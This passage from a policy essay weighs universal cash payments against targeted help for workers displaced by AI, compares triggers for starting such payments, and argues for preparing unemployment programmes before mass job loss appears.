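The drawback of paying everyone is the cost. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for every American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending other than defence and interest. That is about twenty times the $250 billion a year it would cost to support displaced workers for three years at China's rate of layoffs, yet each displaced worker would receive a third less than with that support. Much of the money would go to people who had lost nothing. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* opposes equal payments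 for this reason and proposes spending any revenue from AI on creating jobs and on targeted help.

Some proposals would start small or take effect only if needed. Marinescu suggests a modest universal payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector, that the government could increase if jobs became scarce. Alex Bores, who was running for federal office, proposed an "AI dividend" that would begin only if AI displaced large numbers of workers. He compared it to fire insurance in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). According to Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*, the payments would depend on signs such as a sustained fall in the share of people in the labour force, falling wages in affected industries, or rising productivity without more jobs.

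Anthropic would use the unemployment rate as the main trigger for its proposals, while also watching other figures. A trigger based on unemployment could miss most of the job loss, because unemployment accounted for only a third of the fall in employment in Chinese cities and accounts for the same share in the permanent-loss scenario of Dynan and colleagues. The participation rate can overstate the loss, because it also falls when a population ages or more young people study. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job would avoid most of both problems, though it would still miss new graduates.

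Cash for everyone is a poor answer to the slow case, because a much smaller total, paid only to displaced workers, could give each of them more. It becomes more reasonable in the fast case, particularly for people who have never had a job and so have no old wage to replace. Starting with a small payment that can grow seems better than starting with a large one, since it would give the government a tested way to pay people.

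### Whether existing programmes are enough

Some officials doubt that governments need any of these policies yet. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, has insisted that AI will make workers more productive rather than replace them, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. Pierre Yared, acting chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, warned against measures that could "hamper the amount of innovation" but accepted that the government should limit temporary disruption.

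Researchers have so far found no mass displacement from AI in the employment figures, and a large new programme could spend money on a problem that never arises. If AI displaces workers slowly, existing unemployment insurance, with better coverage and perhaps wage insurance for older workers, might be nearly enough.

The case for waiting for clear evidence of mass displacement is weaker when it comes to preparing programmes. China ordered its enterprises to open re-employment service centres only after they had laid off millions of people. The American trade-assistance programme helped nobody for its first seven years, and a later scheme for counties that lost jobs to trade with Mexico and Canada took over three years to issue guidelines and start paying out. A government that waits for clear evidence will probably start building its programmes after many people have already lost their jobs.

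Several steps cost little and make sense even if AI displaces few people, because they would also help people who lose their jobs for other reasons. States could replace the unemployment insurance computer systems that failed in the pandemic. Congress could set in advance the conditions for extending unemployment benefits, and statistical agencies could track hiring as closely as dismissals. None of these steps would slow innovation, which is the harm Yared fears.
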